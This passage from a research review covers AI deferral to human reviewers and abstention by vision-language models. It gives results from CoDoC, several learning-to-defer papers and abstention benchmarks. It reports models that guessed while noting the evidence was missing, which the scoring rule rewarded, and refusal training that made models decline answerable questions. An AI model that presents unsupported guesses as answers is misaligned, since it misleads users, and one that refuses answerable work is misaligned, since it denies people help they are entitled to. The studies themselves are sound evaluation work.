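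The deferral region consists of all scores with a positive advantage. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the operating point is 0.5. Among women with cancer, 6% scored between 0.4 and 0.5 and were flagged by a reader, compared with 1% of women without cancer. The advantage is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 percentage points, so CoDoC defers new cases with these scores to a reader.

A simpler method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that works best on past cases. When those cases include few cancers, many pairs do equally well. Suppose the model gave a score of 0.31 to one cancer that it missed and the reader found, and the nearest cases in which deferring would do harm have scores of 0.12 and 0.44. Deferring between 0.30 and 0.32 gives the same result on these cases as deferring between 0.13 and 0.43, but the wider range would send far more new patients to the reader. One more cancer in the data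 could also move the best thresholds a long way.

CoDoC avoids this by smoothing. It replaces each past case with a bump centred on its score and adds the bumps together, so the advantage becomes a smooth curve that crosses zero at definite points. A separate set of cases determines the width of the bumps. When there were many past cases, smoothing and threshold search gave nearly identical results. Smoothing did better on data from a New York hospital, where only 26 cancers were available for fitting the rule.

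### Results for mammograms and chest X-rays

For breast screening, Dvijotham and colleagues used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. English screening normally uses two readers, with a third opinion to settle disagreements. The researchers fitted CoDoC to 12,169 other cases, including 243 cancers, and used a larger set to choose between versions of the rule.

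| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC with double reading was slightly better than double reading alone on both measures and needed a third of the human readings. A second setting raised sensitivity to 71.0%, with a specificity of 95.1%. The main claim, repeated in the 2023 version, is a 25% reduction in false positives. But the table implies a reduction of about 20%, since the share of healthy women flagged fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. The reported 66% cut in workload matches the fall from 2.1 readings to 0.7.

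Deferral to a single reader was not a clear improvement on double reading, although the preprint also describes it as more accurate, with only 15% of one reader's workload. Specificity was 0.4 points higher, but sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means about 13 more missed cancers among the 414.

CoDoC improved the sensitivity, the specificity or both for every individual reader, including readers whose past opinions it had not learned from. It also deferred to the reader more often for women over 70, although the rule had no information about age. The model's specificity was much worse than the readers' in that group, and CoDoC recovered much of the loss but did not beat the reader.

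At the New York hospital, CoDoC matched the readers' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so 96.7% corresponds to one miss, and two more misses would have lowered sensitivity to 90%.

The tuberculosis study used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Five commercial products and a group of three radiologists had each judged who needed a laboratory test. The study fitted CoDoC on half the cases and tested it on the other half. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

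| Product | Sensitivity, model alone | Sensitivity, CoDoC | Specificity, model alone | Specificity, CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

The researchers count the first three products as successes. Specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 points with little loss of sensitivity, and the system required one human reading for every three or four people. For products 4 and 5, specificity also rose, but sensitivity fell by a point or more. A hospital could make a similar trade-off without involving radiologists by raising the product's own operating point.

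Dvijotham and colleagues then tested whether a better rule could have helped these two products by fitting up to ten separate deferral regions directly to the test cases. In practice, no rule based on the score could beat the result, yet it was very close to the performance of the model alone. The two products were much more accurate than the radiologists, and their scores could not be used to identify cases on which the radiologists did better. A rule that used the X-ray or the patient's history might find such cases, but the study did not test one.

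This check needs only past scores, opinions and diagnoses, so a hospital can use it before deployment to rule out a deferral rule that would not improve its results.

All these results reuse past human readings. No one read a mammogram in response to a CoDoC deferral, so the results depend on the assumption that a reader would give the same opinion in a stream of deferred cases as in ordinary work. In the English data, second readers could also see the first reader's opinion, so the two readings were not independent.

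### Several reviewers to choose from

A hospital with several reviewers has to decide whether to defer and to whom. The obvious extension of the Mozannar–Sontag loss gives the model one "defer" output for each reviewer. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the team perform worse as reviewers are added.

With several reviewers, the best output for each label is its probability divided by one plus the sum of the reviewers' accuracies, so adding reviewers shrinks the gap between labels. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.60 and its closest rival 0.30. With one reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.32 and 0.16. With 20 such reviewers, they are 0.032 and 0.016. The correct label still has the higher output, but the gap is so small that a network with limited training data confuses the two labels more often.

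The proposed remedy, PiCCE, includes only one reviewer in the loss for each training image, the one the network currently scores highest among those who labelled the image correctly. This replaces the sum of accuracies with the probability that at least one reviewer is right, which cannot exceed 1. The table compares error rates for the whole team.

| Images and experts | Number of experts | Standard loss | PiCCE |
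|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated dog experts | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone, real annotators | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang, real annotators | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

With the standard loss, adding experts raised the error rate in all three collections. With PiCCE, adding experts lowered it in two of them but still raised it on Chaoyang. A version of PiCCE built on a different basic loss brought the Chaoyang error rate down from 1.5% to 1.0%. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

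### When human labels are scarce

Training a routing rule can require the reviewer to label thousands of images whose true labels the hospital already has. To reduce this work, Mozannar and Sontag trained a second model on the 5,000 photographs for which they had human labels, to predict whether the reviewer would be wrong. They then used its predictions for the other 50,000. The joint result in the CIFAR-10H table comes from this method.

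Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, use one model for a group of reviewers. It summarises each reviewer from a small set of past answers, predicts which images they will label correctly, and can adapt to a new reviewer without retraining. With 100 labels from each expert, the classifier and experts together reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone. All the experts were simulated, and each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, a pattern that is easy to learn from a few examples. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs consistent answers in the initial set and that noise in them can badly reduce its accuracy. When the simulated experts could identify only two of the ten classes, every version of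 the system did worse than the classifier alone.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a routing rule at all. They build a conformal prediction set for each image. If the set contains one label, the model answers. If it contains several, the system defers to the reviewer who has been best at telling those labels apart:

score = past images she labelled correctly ÷ past images for which both her answer and the true label are in the set

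When the remaining diagnoses are urticaria and shingles, the system ignores each expert's record on cellulitis and picks the person who best distinguishes those two conditions. On CIFAR-10H, the method came close to the accuracy of the trained methods using 1,500 labels per expert, while they used 50,000. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, it beat all of them with two of three networks. When labels were scarce, it could beat the trained methods with 91.3% fewer labels.

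The score can overstate a reviewer's accuracy because it leaves out answers that are not in the set. Suppose a reviewer saw 20 past cases of urticaria or shingles, called eight of them cellulitis and got 11 of the other 12 right. Her score would be 92%, although she was right in only 11 of the 20 cases. The decision to defer also depends only on the model's uncertainty, so the system defers when the model is unsure even if every reviewer is less accurate than the model. Bary and colleagues limit this problem by choosing the target capture rate that gives the best team accuracy on a validation set, but they do not compare model and reviewer image by image.

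### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

The methods described so far assume that a reviewer is as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also reports a decline among annotators of CIFAR-10H who had passed the attention checks, though only nine of the dataset's 2,571 annotators lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session.

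Their system adds a recurrent network to the "defer" output. This network carries information from one image to the next and can learn how accuracy usually changes during a session. It also receives the reviewer's most recent result, which in practice is known only for images that the system deferred and somebody later checked. The table gives team accuracy for simulated experts whose accuracy follows the curves of three real annotators.

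| Annotator | Rule that ignores time | Rule with time and recent results | Same rule without recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Nearly all the gain came from knowing the usual pattern in advance. Recent results helped more when the simulated expert departed from that pattern, but they still added at most about 0.6 points for annotator 454.

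Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers, and the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. The replay shows that the method copes with real differences in difficulty between images. But because the accuracy curves came from the same answers, it does not show that an annotator who tired after 120 photographs one day would do so the next.

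One chest X-ray experiment used an exaggerated version of the pattern of a radiologist's working week, taken from a fatigue study, so that differences between the methods would be visible. The average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but because of the exaggeration, this increase does not estimate the benefit in a real department.

A system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no new information about her performance, so it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring an image to check whether she has. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the available experts and their reliability change over time and the system learns only from the choices it makes.

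### Combining answers instead of choosing one

Every method above takes its answer from either the model or a human. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove with an example that this can waste information. Suppose four diagnoses are equally common, and each depends on one fact from the scan and one from the patient's history:

| | No fever in the history | Fever in the history |
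|---|---|---|
| No shadow on the scan | Diagnosis A | Diagnosis B |
| Shadow on the scan | Diagnosis C | Diagnosis D |

Suppose a model sees only a patient's scan and a doctor knows only the patient's history. Each source narrows the diagnosis to two equally likely possibilities, so the model and the doctor are each right half the time. A system that chooses between them for each patient is also right half the time, however it chooses. A second model that receives both the scan and the history is always right, because only one diagnosis fits both.

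In an alternative called "learning to ask", one model answers from the image alone, another answers from the image and the human's input, and a selector decides when to request that input. This is not strictly deferral, because the second model gives the final answer after receiving the human's input. If the number of requests is limited, they should go to the images where they are expected to help most, as with a limited number of reviews.

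A test of learning to ask used about 4,400 chest X-rays that at least three physicians had each checked for four conditions. When the human input was a verdict of healthy or not healthy, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer. When the input was a probability for each condition, accuracy rose by up to about five percentage points. However, the model and simulated expert together beat either one alone only when the system requested human input for at least 95% of the images, so it saved almost no work.

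The probabilities were also the share of physicians who had reported each condition, so the second model received the opinions of a small panel, while the learning-to-defer model received one simulated verdict. Part of the improvement may come from having more doctors, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of asking a doctor how sure she is.

### Simulated experts and what they leave out

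Few of these experiments used a person's own answers to the images that the system deferred.

| Study | Images | Source of the human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | Everyday photographs | Invented experts, and random draws from each photograph's crowd labels |
| Ramgolam and colleagues | Photographs, clothing, road signs | Ten invented experts |
| Bary and colleagues | Everyday photographs | Crowd labels, with generated labels for the training photographs |
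| | Skin lesions | Nine invented experts |
| Mou and colleagues | Everyday photographs | Accuracy curves and replayed answers from three annotators |
| | Chest X-rays | An invented radiologist with exaggerated fatigue |
| Pugnana and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Random draws based on several physicians' labels |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Mammograms, chest X-rays | Past readings by clinicians |

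A simulated expert usually knows some classes and guesses on the rest, so it labels a blurred cat as accurately as a sharp one. The same applies to labels generated from how often people confuse one class with another. Learning to defer is necessary because model and reviewer may struggle with the same images, as the networks and dermatologists did in Cino and colleagues' study, and these simulations remove that problem.

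Simulating an expert by drawing from the crowd labels for each CIFAR-10H photograph is more realistic, because a photograph that confused many people will also confuse the simulated expert. But each answer may come from a different person, so the simulated expert lacks an individual's habits, special skills and periods of poor performance. A deferral rule that works for this average worker may not suit any individual.

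Many experiments also use a deliberately weak model. Mozannar and Sontag used a network with 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their tests with simulated experts, although they could have reached 96.2%. Ramgolam and colleagues chose a very small network because a strong one would be nearly perfect on such photographs and leave nothing to defer. Weak models are reasonable for comparing routing rules, but the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a hospital with a good model would achieve.

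The main proposals are to collect better human data and to test deferral with people. Mou and colleagues want records from real working sessions, which would show whether fatigue affects difficult cases more than easy ones. They warn that employers could use such records to monitor staff, and recommend using them only for the routing decision. Pugnana and colleagues want systems that learn what to ask for as well as when to ask, so that a system might request a probability for one image and a written finding for another. Dvijotham and colleagues call for research on costs and for prospective studies with readers to measure how clinicians perform when CoDoC is in use.

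## Whether vision-language models decline when the image cannot settle the question

The recognisers described so far choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in ordinary words, so a physician could give it a photograph of a rash and ask what the rash is or whether it itches. The photograph may be enough to answer the first question but not the second. The model can reply "I can't tell from this picture" without needing a special output for abstention. In tests, these models often give an unsupported answer instead.

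### Confidence and refusal in free text

When a model abstains in words, researchers have to decide which replies count as abstentions. "Probably shingles, but I can't be sure" could be an answer or an abstention. Researchers usually leave this decision to a second language model, called a judge. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to separate refusals that cite missing evidence from those that cite safety or give no clear reason. The judge also flagged mixed replies, in which the model declines the question and then tries to answer it.

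Confidence is harder to measure too. Softmax now gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) instead of each diagnosis. If a model gives "hives" 0.45 and "urticaria" 0.45, its top token has a probability of only 0.45, although 90% of the probability is on one diagnosis. Researchers use several measures:

- **Token probabilities.** The program averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or calculates their entropy. Companies often don't release these numbers for commercial models.
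- **Repeated samples.** The program asks the same question several times and measures disagreement. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning. If ten answers are four "hives", four "urticaria" and two "shingles", the entropy is 1.05 by wording but 0.50 by meaning.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number, such as 90%. In a related method, P(True), the model sees its own answer again and the program reads the probability it gives to the word "True".
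- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the image can settle the question.

Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but the answer may have little to do with how the model reached its conclusion. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the visual description and reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B writes before it answers. In 64% to 73% of cases, the model's stated confidence in what it had seen barely changed. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give separate confidence scores for what it sees and how it reasons. After that training, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in 70% to 79% of cases, so it depended even less on what the model had written. *Small Vision-Language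 Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on degraded images and reached the conclusion in its title.

The best uncertainty measure depends on why the question has no answer. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities, repeated samples, P(True) and stated confidence on LLaVA-1.6 7B, an older open model. On one set of visual questions, they were almost equally good. When the researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, a threshold on token probability handled 41.3% of matched pairs correctly, compared with 25.7% for stated confidence and 24.6% for no threshold.

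### A matched pair and how to score it

A test of only unanswerable questions would give full marks to a model that refuses everything. Researchers therefore match each unanswerable question with a similar one that has an answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses a physics simulator to create such pairs. In one pair, both videos show the same seesaw. The first runs until the outcome is visible. The second stops earlier, when tiny differences in the starting conditions could still change the result, so the model should decline to answer.

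Suppose the seesaw tips left in the full video. Three models might respond as follows:

| Model | Full video | Shortened video | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | "left" | "left" | 1 of 2 |
| Always declines | declines | declines | 1 of 2 |
| Declines only without evidence | "left" | declines | 2 of 2 |

A simple count gives the first two models 50% each. The TRAPSBench score gives them both zero:

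score = accuracy on answerable videos × (share of unanswerable videos declined − share of answerable videos declined)

A negative difference counts as zero. The model that always answers scores 1 × (0 − 0) = 0, the one that always declines scores 0 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the third scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

The benchmark has 1,404 pairs. In 202 of them a wall hides the outcome, and in 500 the video stops too early. The other 702 show the full video but change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that never appears.

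Matching doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the wording or the image alone can reveal which questions are unanswerable. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a classifier on only the text of the questions and options in a benchmark called MM-UPD, and it identified the unanswerable ones with 90% accuracy. In another benchmark, blanked-out table cells revealed which questions were unanswerable. For their own benchmark of unedited photographs, VAD-R, they removed questions with such clues until classifiers given only the text or only the image did no better than chance.

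### How often models decline

Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models: six versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, five of GPT-5, three of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. When the instructions did not mention abstention, the best score was 0.292, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It answered 63% of the answerable videos correctly, and declined 49% of the unanswerable ones and 1.5% of the answerable ones. (These averages multiply to 0.30. The official figure averages the scores from four groups of pairs.)

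The researchers also told the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Unanswerable declined, no instruction | Score | Unanswerable declined, with instruction | Answerable declined, with instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 0.292 | 78% | 4.3% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 0.197 | 86% | 4.9% | 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 0.126 | 64% | 1.7% | 0.447 |
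| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 0.018 | 34% | 0.9% | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 0.142 | 39% | 8.9% | 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 0.160 | 76% | 25.6% | 0.215 |

The instruction helped the large commercial models most. With it, Gemma also declined far more of the unanswerable videos, but it refused a quarter of the answerable ones too. Without the instruction, models typically detected faulty questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort declined 14.6% of the faulty questions about the seesaw and similar scenes, but only 0.1% of the videos that stopped too early.

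Newer models do better, but still not well. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and eight open models on 1,721 questions about real videos. Their benchmark, ClueProbe, adds a middle category in which the answer is out of sight but visible clues narrow it down. The right response to these questions is a guess that admits its uncertainty. Without encouragement to decline, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash 39.4%, compared with 2.9% to 26.5% for the open models. When the instructions allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 78.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 86.2%. Neither refused more than 0.5% of the answerable questions.

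Neither TRAPSBench nor ClueProbe covers the strongest models available in December 2026, so their rates may already be out of date.

Tests with blank images overstate how often models decline unanswerable questions about real scenes. Without being told that it could decline, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions about a blank video but only 40% of a sample of unanswerable questions about real scenes. With no video, it declined 5.2% of the unanswerable questions. Refusals also varied by question type in *OneScene-Bench* (2026), where Gemma-4-31B received questions without their images and refused 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting. Three other open models refused none of the questions.

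### Guessing about objects the model never saw

In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made models look for the evidence themselves. In their benchmark, ActSpace-Bench, a model starts from one view of a real indoor scene and moves through photographs of it for up to 40 steps. It then answers several questions about distances and directions, or replies that it cannot determine the answer. For 63 questions, the researchers masked every view of an object needed to answer them.

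Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in 37.4% of its episodes that it had never seen an object, but answered anyway. In one episode it wrote "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". The model declined none of the 63 unanswerable questions and still had the highest overall score.

| Model | Overall score | Answerable questions attempted | Score on attempts | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
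| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 100% | 79.2 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 87.4% | 81.5 | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | 95.3% | 67.5 | 15.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 60.8% | 87.1 | 84.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | 79.2% | 56.7 | 50.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 72.4% | 55.3 | 44.4% |

The scoring rule explains how a model that never declines can come first:

overall score = (1 − u) × share attempted × score on attempts + u × share of unanswerable questions declined

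Here u is the share of unanswerable questions, which the published scores imply is about 6.6%. Opus therefore gets 0.934 × 1.00 × 79.2 = 74.0. Terra gets 0.934 × 0.608 × 87.1 = 49.5 from answerable questions and only 5.6 from declining 84.1% of the unanswerable ones.

This rule gives no penalty for a wrong answer and no credit for declining an answerable question. With four options, a blind guess at an answerable question is right a quarter of the time, so declining scores better on average only if the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 20%. If the penalty for each wrong answer were more than a third of a point, blind guessing would lose points on average. Liu and colleagues recognise the problem and report the rate of correct refusals separately.

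Terra's low score is only partly due to caution. Models could keep only the starting image and the eight most recent views, and Terra declined 71.1% of the questions for which it had seen the evidence but no longer had it. Even when the researchers ruled out poor searching by showing Opus the ideal route past all the unmasked objects, it declined only nine of the 63 unanswerable questions and guessed on the rest.

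### Instructions and training

An instruction to decline is the easiest remedy to apply, but its effect on accuracy for answerable questions varies widely. *Knowing When Not to Answer* altered exam questions with images so that some had no supportable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of these by default and 41.7% after a warning about the consequences of wrong answers, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%. Having a second copy of the model check each answer, without the warning, raised the share of unanswerable questions declined to 82.9% but cut accuracy on answerable ones to 38.2%. In Hasanov and colleagues' study, an instruction made LLaVA-1.6 decline 93.8% of unanswerable questions, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

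Training can reward abstention. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, then by Chow's rule the model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing r directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for naming the missing information. Both studies used text-only questions, so they don't show whether the method works for images.

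For images, most of the evidence comes from models trained on example refusals. Suresh and colleagues trained three small open models this way, and the share of unanswerable questions they refused rose from 14–35% to 88–95%. But up to 31% of one model's replies were mixed. None of the trained models refused to describe a picture, though that is about the easiest answerable request.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger downside on ClueProbe. They trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 questions, changing only the target answers for the 147 questions with partial clues. One version learned to refuse these, and the other learned to give a hedged guess and name the clue. A third learned to give the hedged guesses both with and without instructions that mention guessing. The figures below come from tests with those instructions.

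| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Partial clues: suitable guess | Partial clues: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 51.3% | 86.8% |
| Refusals | 79.9% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 91.6% | 99.2% |
| Hedged guesses | 84.4% | 2.1% | 40.4% | 30.8% | 87.3% |
| Hedged guesses, with and without instructions | 88.0% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 17.5% | 80.2% |

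Refusal training taught the model to decline whenever any evidence was missing, and it came to decline questions that the video answered. Training on guesses avoided the extra refusals, but the model hedged on some answers it should have stated plainly, which the benchmark counts as failures. The third version was the best at guessing, but it declined only 63.5% of questions about blank videos, compared with 99.5% before training.

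He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, makes the model decide before it writes an answer:

1. A probe reads the network's internal activations and estimates the probability that the question is answerable.
2. The model calculates its own probability of writing "A" for answerable or "U" for unanswerable.
3. The program averages the two estimates and inserts the more probable letter.
4. The model writes its reasoning and its answer or refusal. During training, a penalty discourages text that contradicts the letter.

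On VAD-R, this raised how often Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose whether to answer or decline from 56.7% to 86.3%. Its accuracy on three ordinary sets of visual questions changed by less than half a percentage point. But on two benchmarks from outside its training, it chose correctly only 56.8% and 55.4% of the time, up from 53.3% and 50.6%.

### Steering and vetoes

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Hasanov and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They find some features that are more active when the model rightly declines and others that are more active when it rightly answers. When the model processes a new question, they strengthen the first group and weaken the second.

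With steering, LLaVA-1.6 declined 50.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. This was only slightly better than using a threshold on P(True), with which the model declined 48.5% of unanswerable questions and had 30.4% accuracy on answerable ones. With a simpler form of steering, Suresh and colleagues raised refusals by 1 to 15 percentage points and saw no refusals to describe a picture.

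Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, presents ReFrain, a method that limits how many of a model's correct answers are lost to abstention. It works on multiple-choice questions that include "none of the above". A probe scores how answerable each question looks. ReFrain then uses held-out questions to find the highest threshold that keeps the loss of correct answers within the limit. When a question scores below that threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above".

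The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Every method starts from a version of the model with extra training on answerable questions. The last two columns count changes from that version among 5,626 answerable questions, including repeats with the options in a different order.

| Method | Unanswerable declined | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version, no method added | 54.6% | – | – |
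| ReFrain, no loss permitted | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% loss permitted | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Ordinary abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

The first and last uses of the probe differ only in their thresholds, so the choice of threshold accounts for all 298 lost answers. Counting lost answers separately from corrected errors reveals changes that overall accuracy hides. Another method lost 62 correct answers but corrected 41 errors, so its accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

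ReFrain cannot correct errors. Its advantage was smaller on a second set of images, where the version with a 0.5% limit lost no correct answers and declined 66% of unanswerable questions. The model given ordinary abstention training lost four correct answers, corrected five errors and declined about 71% of unanswerable questions.

### Missing information or unused information

A model may answer an unanswerable question because its network does not represent that the evidence is missing. Or the network may represent this, but the information does not affect whether the model answers. In the second case, an instruction or a little training might fix the problem.

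The effect of instructions is good evidence for the second explanation. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort declined 86% of unanswerable videos, up from 30%, while its refusals of answerable ones rose only from 1.5% to 4.9%. A general reluctance to answer would have raised the second rate more. Claude Opus 5.5's notes about unseen objects also support this explanation, as does the ClueProbe training, in which 147 example guesses changed the model's behaviour although the part that processes images stayed fixed.

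Pramono and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-VL-8B for a signal that separates answerable from unanswerable cases. They trained probes on one type of unanswerable video or question and tested them on another. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, and probes did about as well on cases that the model had confidently answered. The researchers then shifted the model's activations towards the "unanswerable" side. When the model had permission to decline, this raised its refusal rate on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Those refusals were mistakes, so the experiment shows that the signal can affect abstention, but not that steering improves it.

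The probes are weaker evidence than the 0.91 suggests. That figure was the highest of 12 results, which went as low as 0.57, and the researchers used the test labels to pick the best network layer for each. Rep2Act's answerability score had an AUROC of 0.93 on VAD-R but about 0.57, little better than chance, on each of the two outside benchmarks. A probe may therefore learn to recognize missing evidence in one dataset without learning a signal that works in others.

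Some of the improvement from prompting also comes from models becoming more reluctant to answer in general. On VAD-R, three commercial models declined 16% of unanswerable questions when asked to answer. When asked whether each question was answerable, they identified 95% of the unanswerable ones but also wrongly called 32% of the answerable ones unanswerable. Suresh and colleagues found that even telling models to refuse requests that "should not be answered", without mentioning evidence, raised refusals by 18 to 41 percentage points.

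For obvious gaps, such as a hidden outcome or an object that never came into view, the evidence favors the explanation that strong models contain a signal that the image is insufficient but often answer anyway. For subtler or unfamiliar gaps, no method here recovers a reliable signal, so the models may not contain one. A hospital could start by giving a model explicit permission to decline, then measure on its own images how often the model answers when it should decline and declines when it should answer.

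Three groups have proposed next steps but have not tested them. Pramono and colleagues propose training on videos with missing evidence and testing on real footage. Hasanov and colleagues want to find features for several kinds of unanswerable question and combine steering with calibrated confidence scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that models should stop exploring when they have enough evidence, and that they need memory that extends beyond the most recent images.

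## How people perform on the images a model hands over

Like the CoDoC study, most simulations of deferral assume that reviewers read a deferred image as they would without AI. In practice, reviewers may be told that the model abstained, and may see the image alongside others that were difficult for the model.

Two experiments tested this assumption. In both, people's answers changed with what the system told them.

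### A notice that the model has deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used the task of deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system deferred the roughly 1% of photographs whose model score fell in a middle range. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

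The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The table gives their accuracy, with the two approximate figures derived from the published averages.

| | No notice of deferral | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 58.4% | 61.9% |
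| Model's prediction | about 57% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on average, and showing them the model's prediction lowered it by 2.4. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. People did best when they were told about the deferral but not shown the prediction.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder, but they did not record how long anyone spent on a photograph. Every participant had also practised with the model beforehand, so even the results on photographs without a message don't measure how people perform without AI. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs took the same test, and the notice helped both.

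### Why a doubtful prediction misleads

People and the model tended to misclassify the same photographs. When shown no message, people were right on about 66% of the photographs the model had classified correctly and 51% of those it had misclassified. A wrong prediction could therefore lower people's accuracy by more than a right one could raise it.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy with no message | 66% | 51% |
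| People's accuracy with the prediction alone | 71% | 42% |
| Share who disagreed with the model before seeing its prediction | 34% | 51% |
| Net share of those who switched to the model's answer | 15% | 17% |

The last row, calculated from the published figures, suggests that people were about equally likely to follow right and wrong predictions. In both cases, roughly one in six of those who would have disagreed with the model gave its answer instead. Wrong predictions did more harm because more people would otherwise have answered correctly.

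The same reasoning gives the conditions under which showing a prediction helps on a yes-or-no question:

change in accuracy = s × [m × (1 − r) − (1 − m) × w]

Here m is the model's accuracy on the deferred images, r is people's unaided accuracy where the model is right, w is their unaided accuracy where it is wrong, and s is the share of people who switch to the model's answer when they disagree with it. With the Serengeti figures, showing people the predictions lowers their accuracy unless m is above about 60%. In the experiment m was 50%, so accuracy fell. In the full set of deferred photographs m was 57.7%, and the formula gives a loss of only about 0.3 points. The harm in the experiment came partly from the researchers' choice of photographs.

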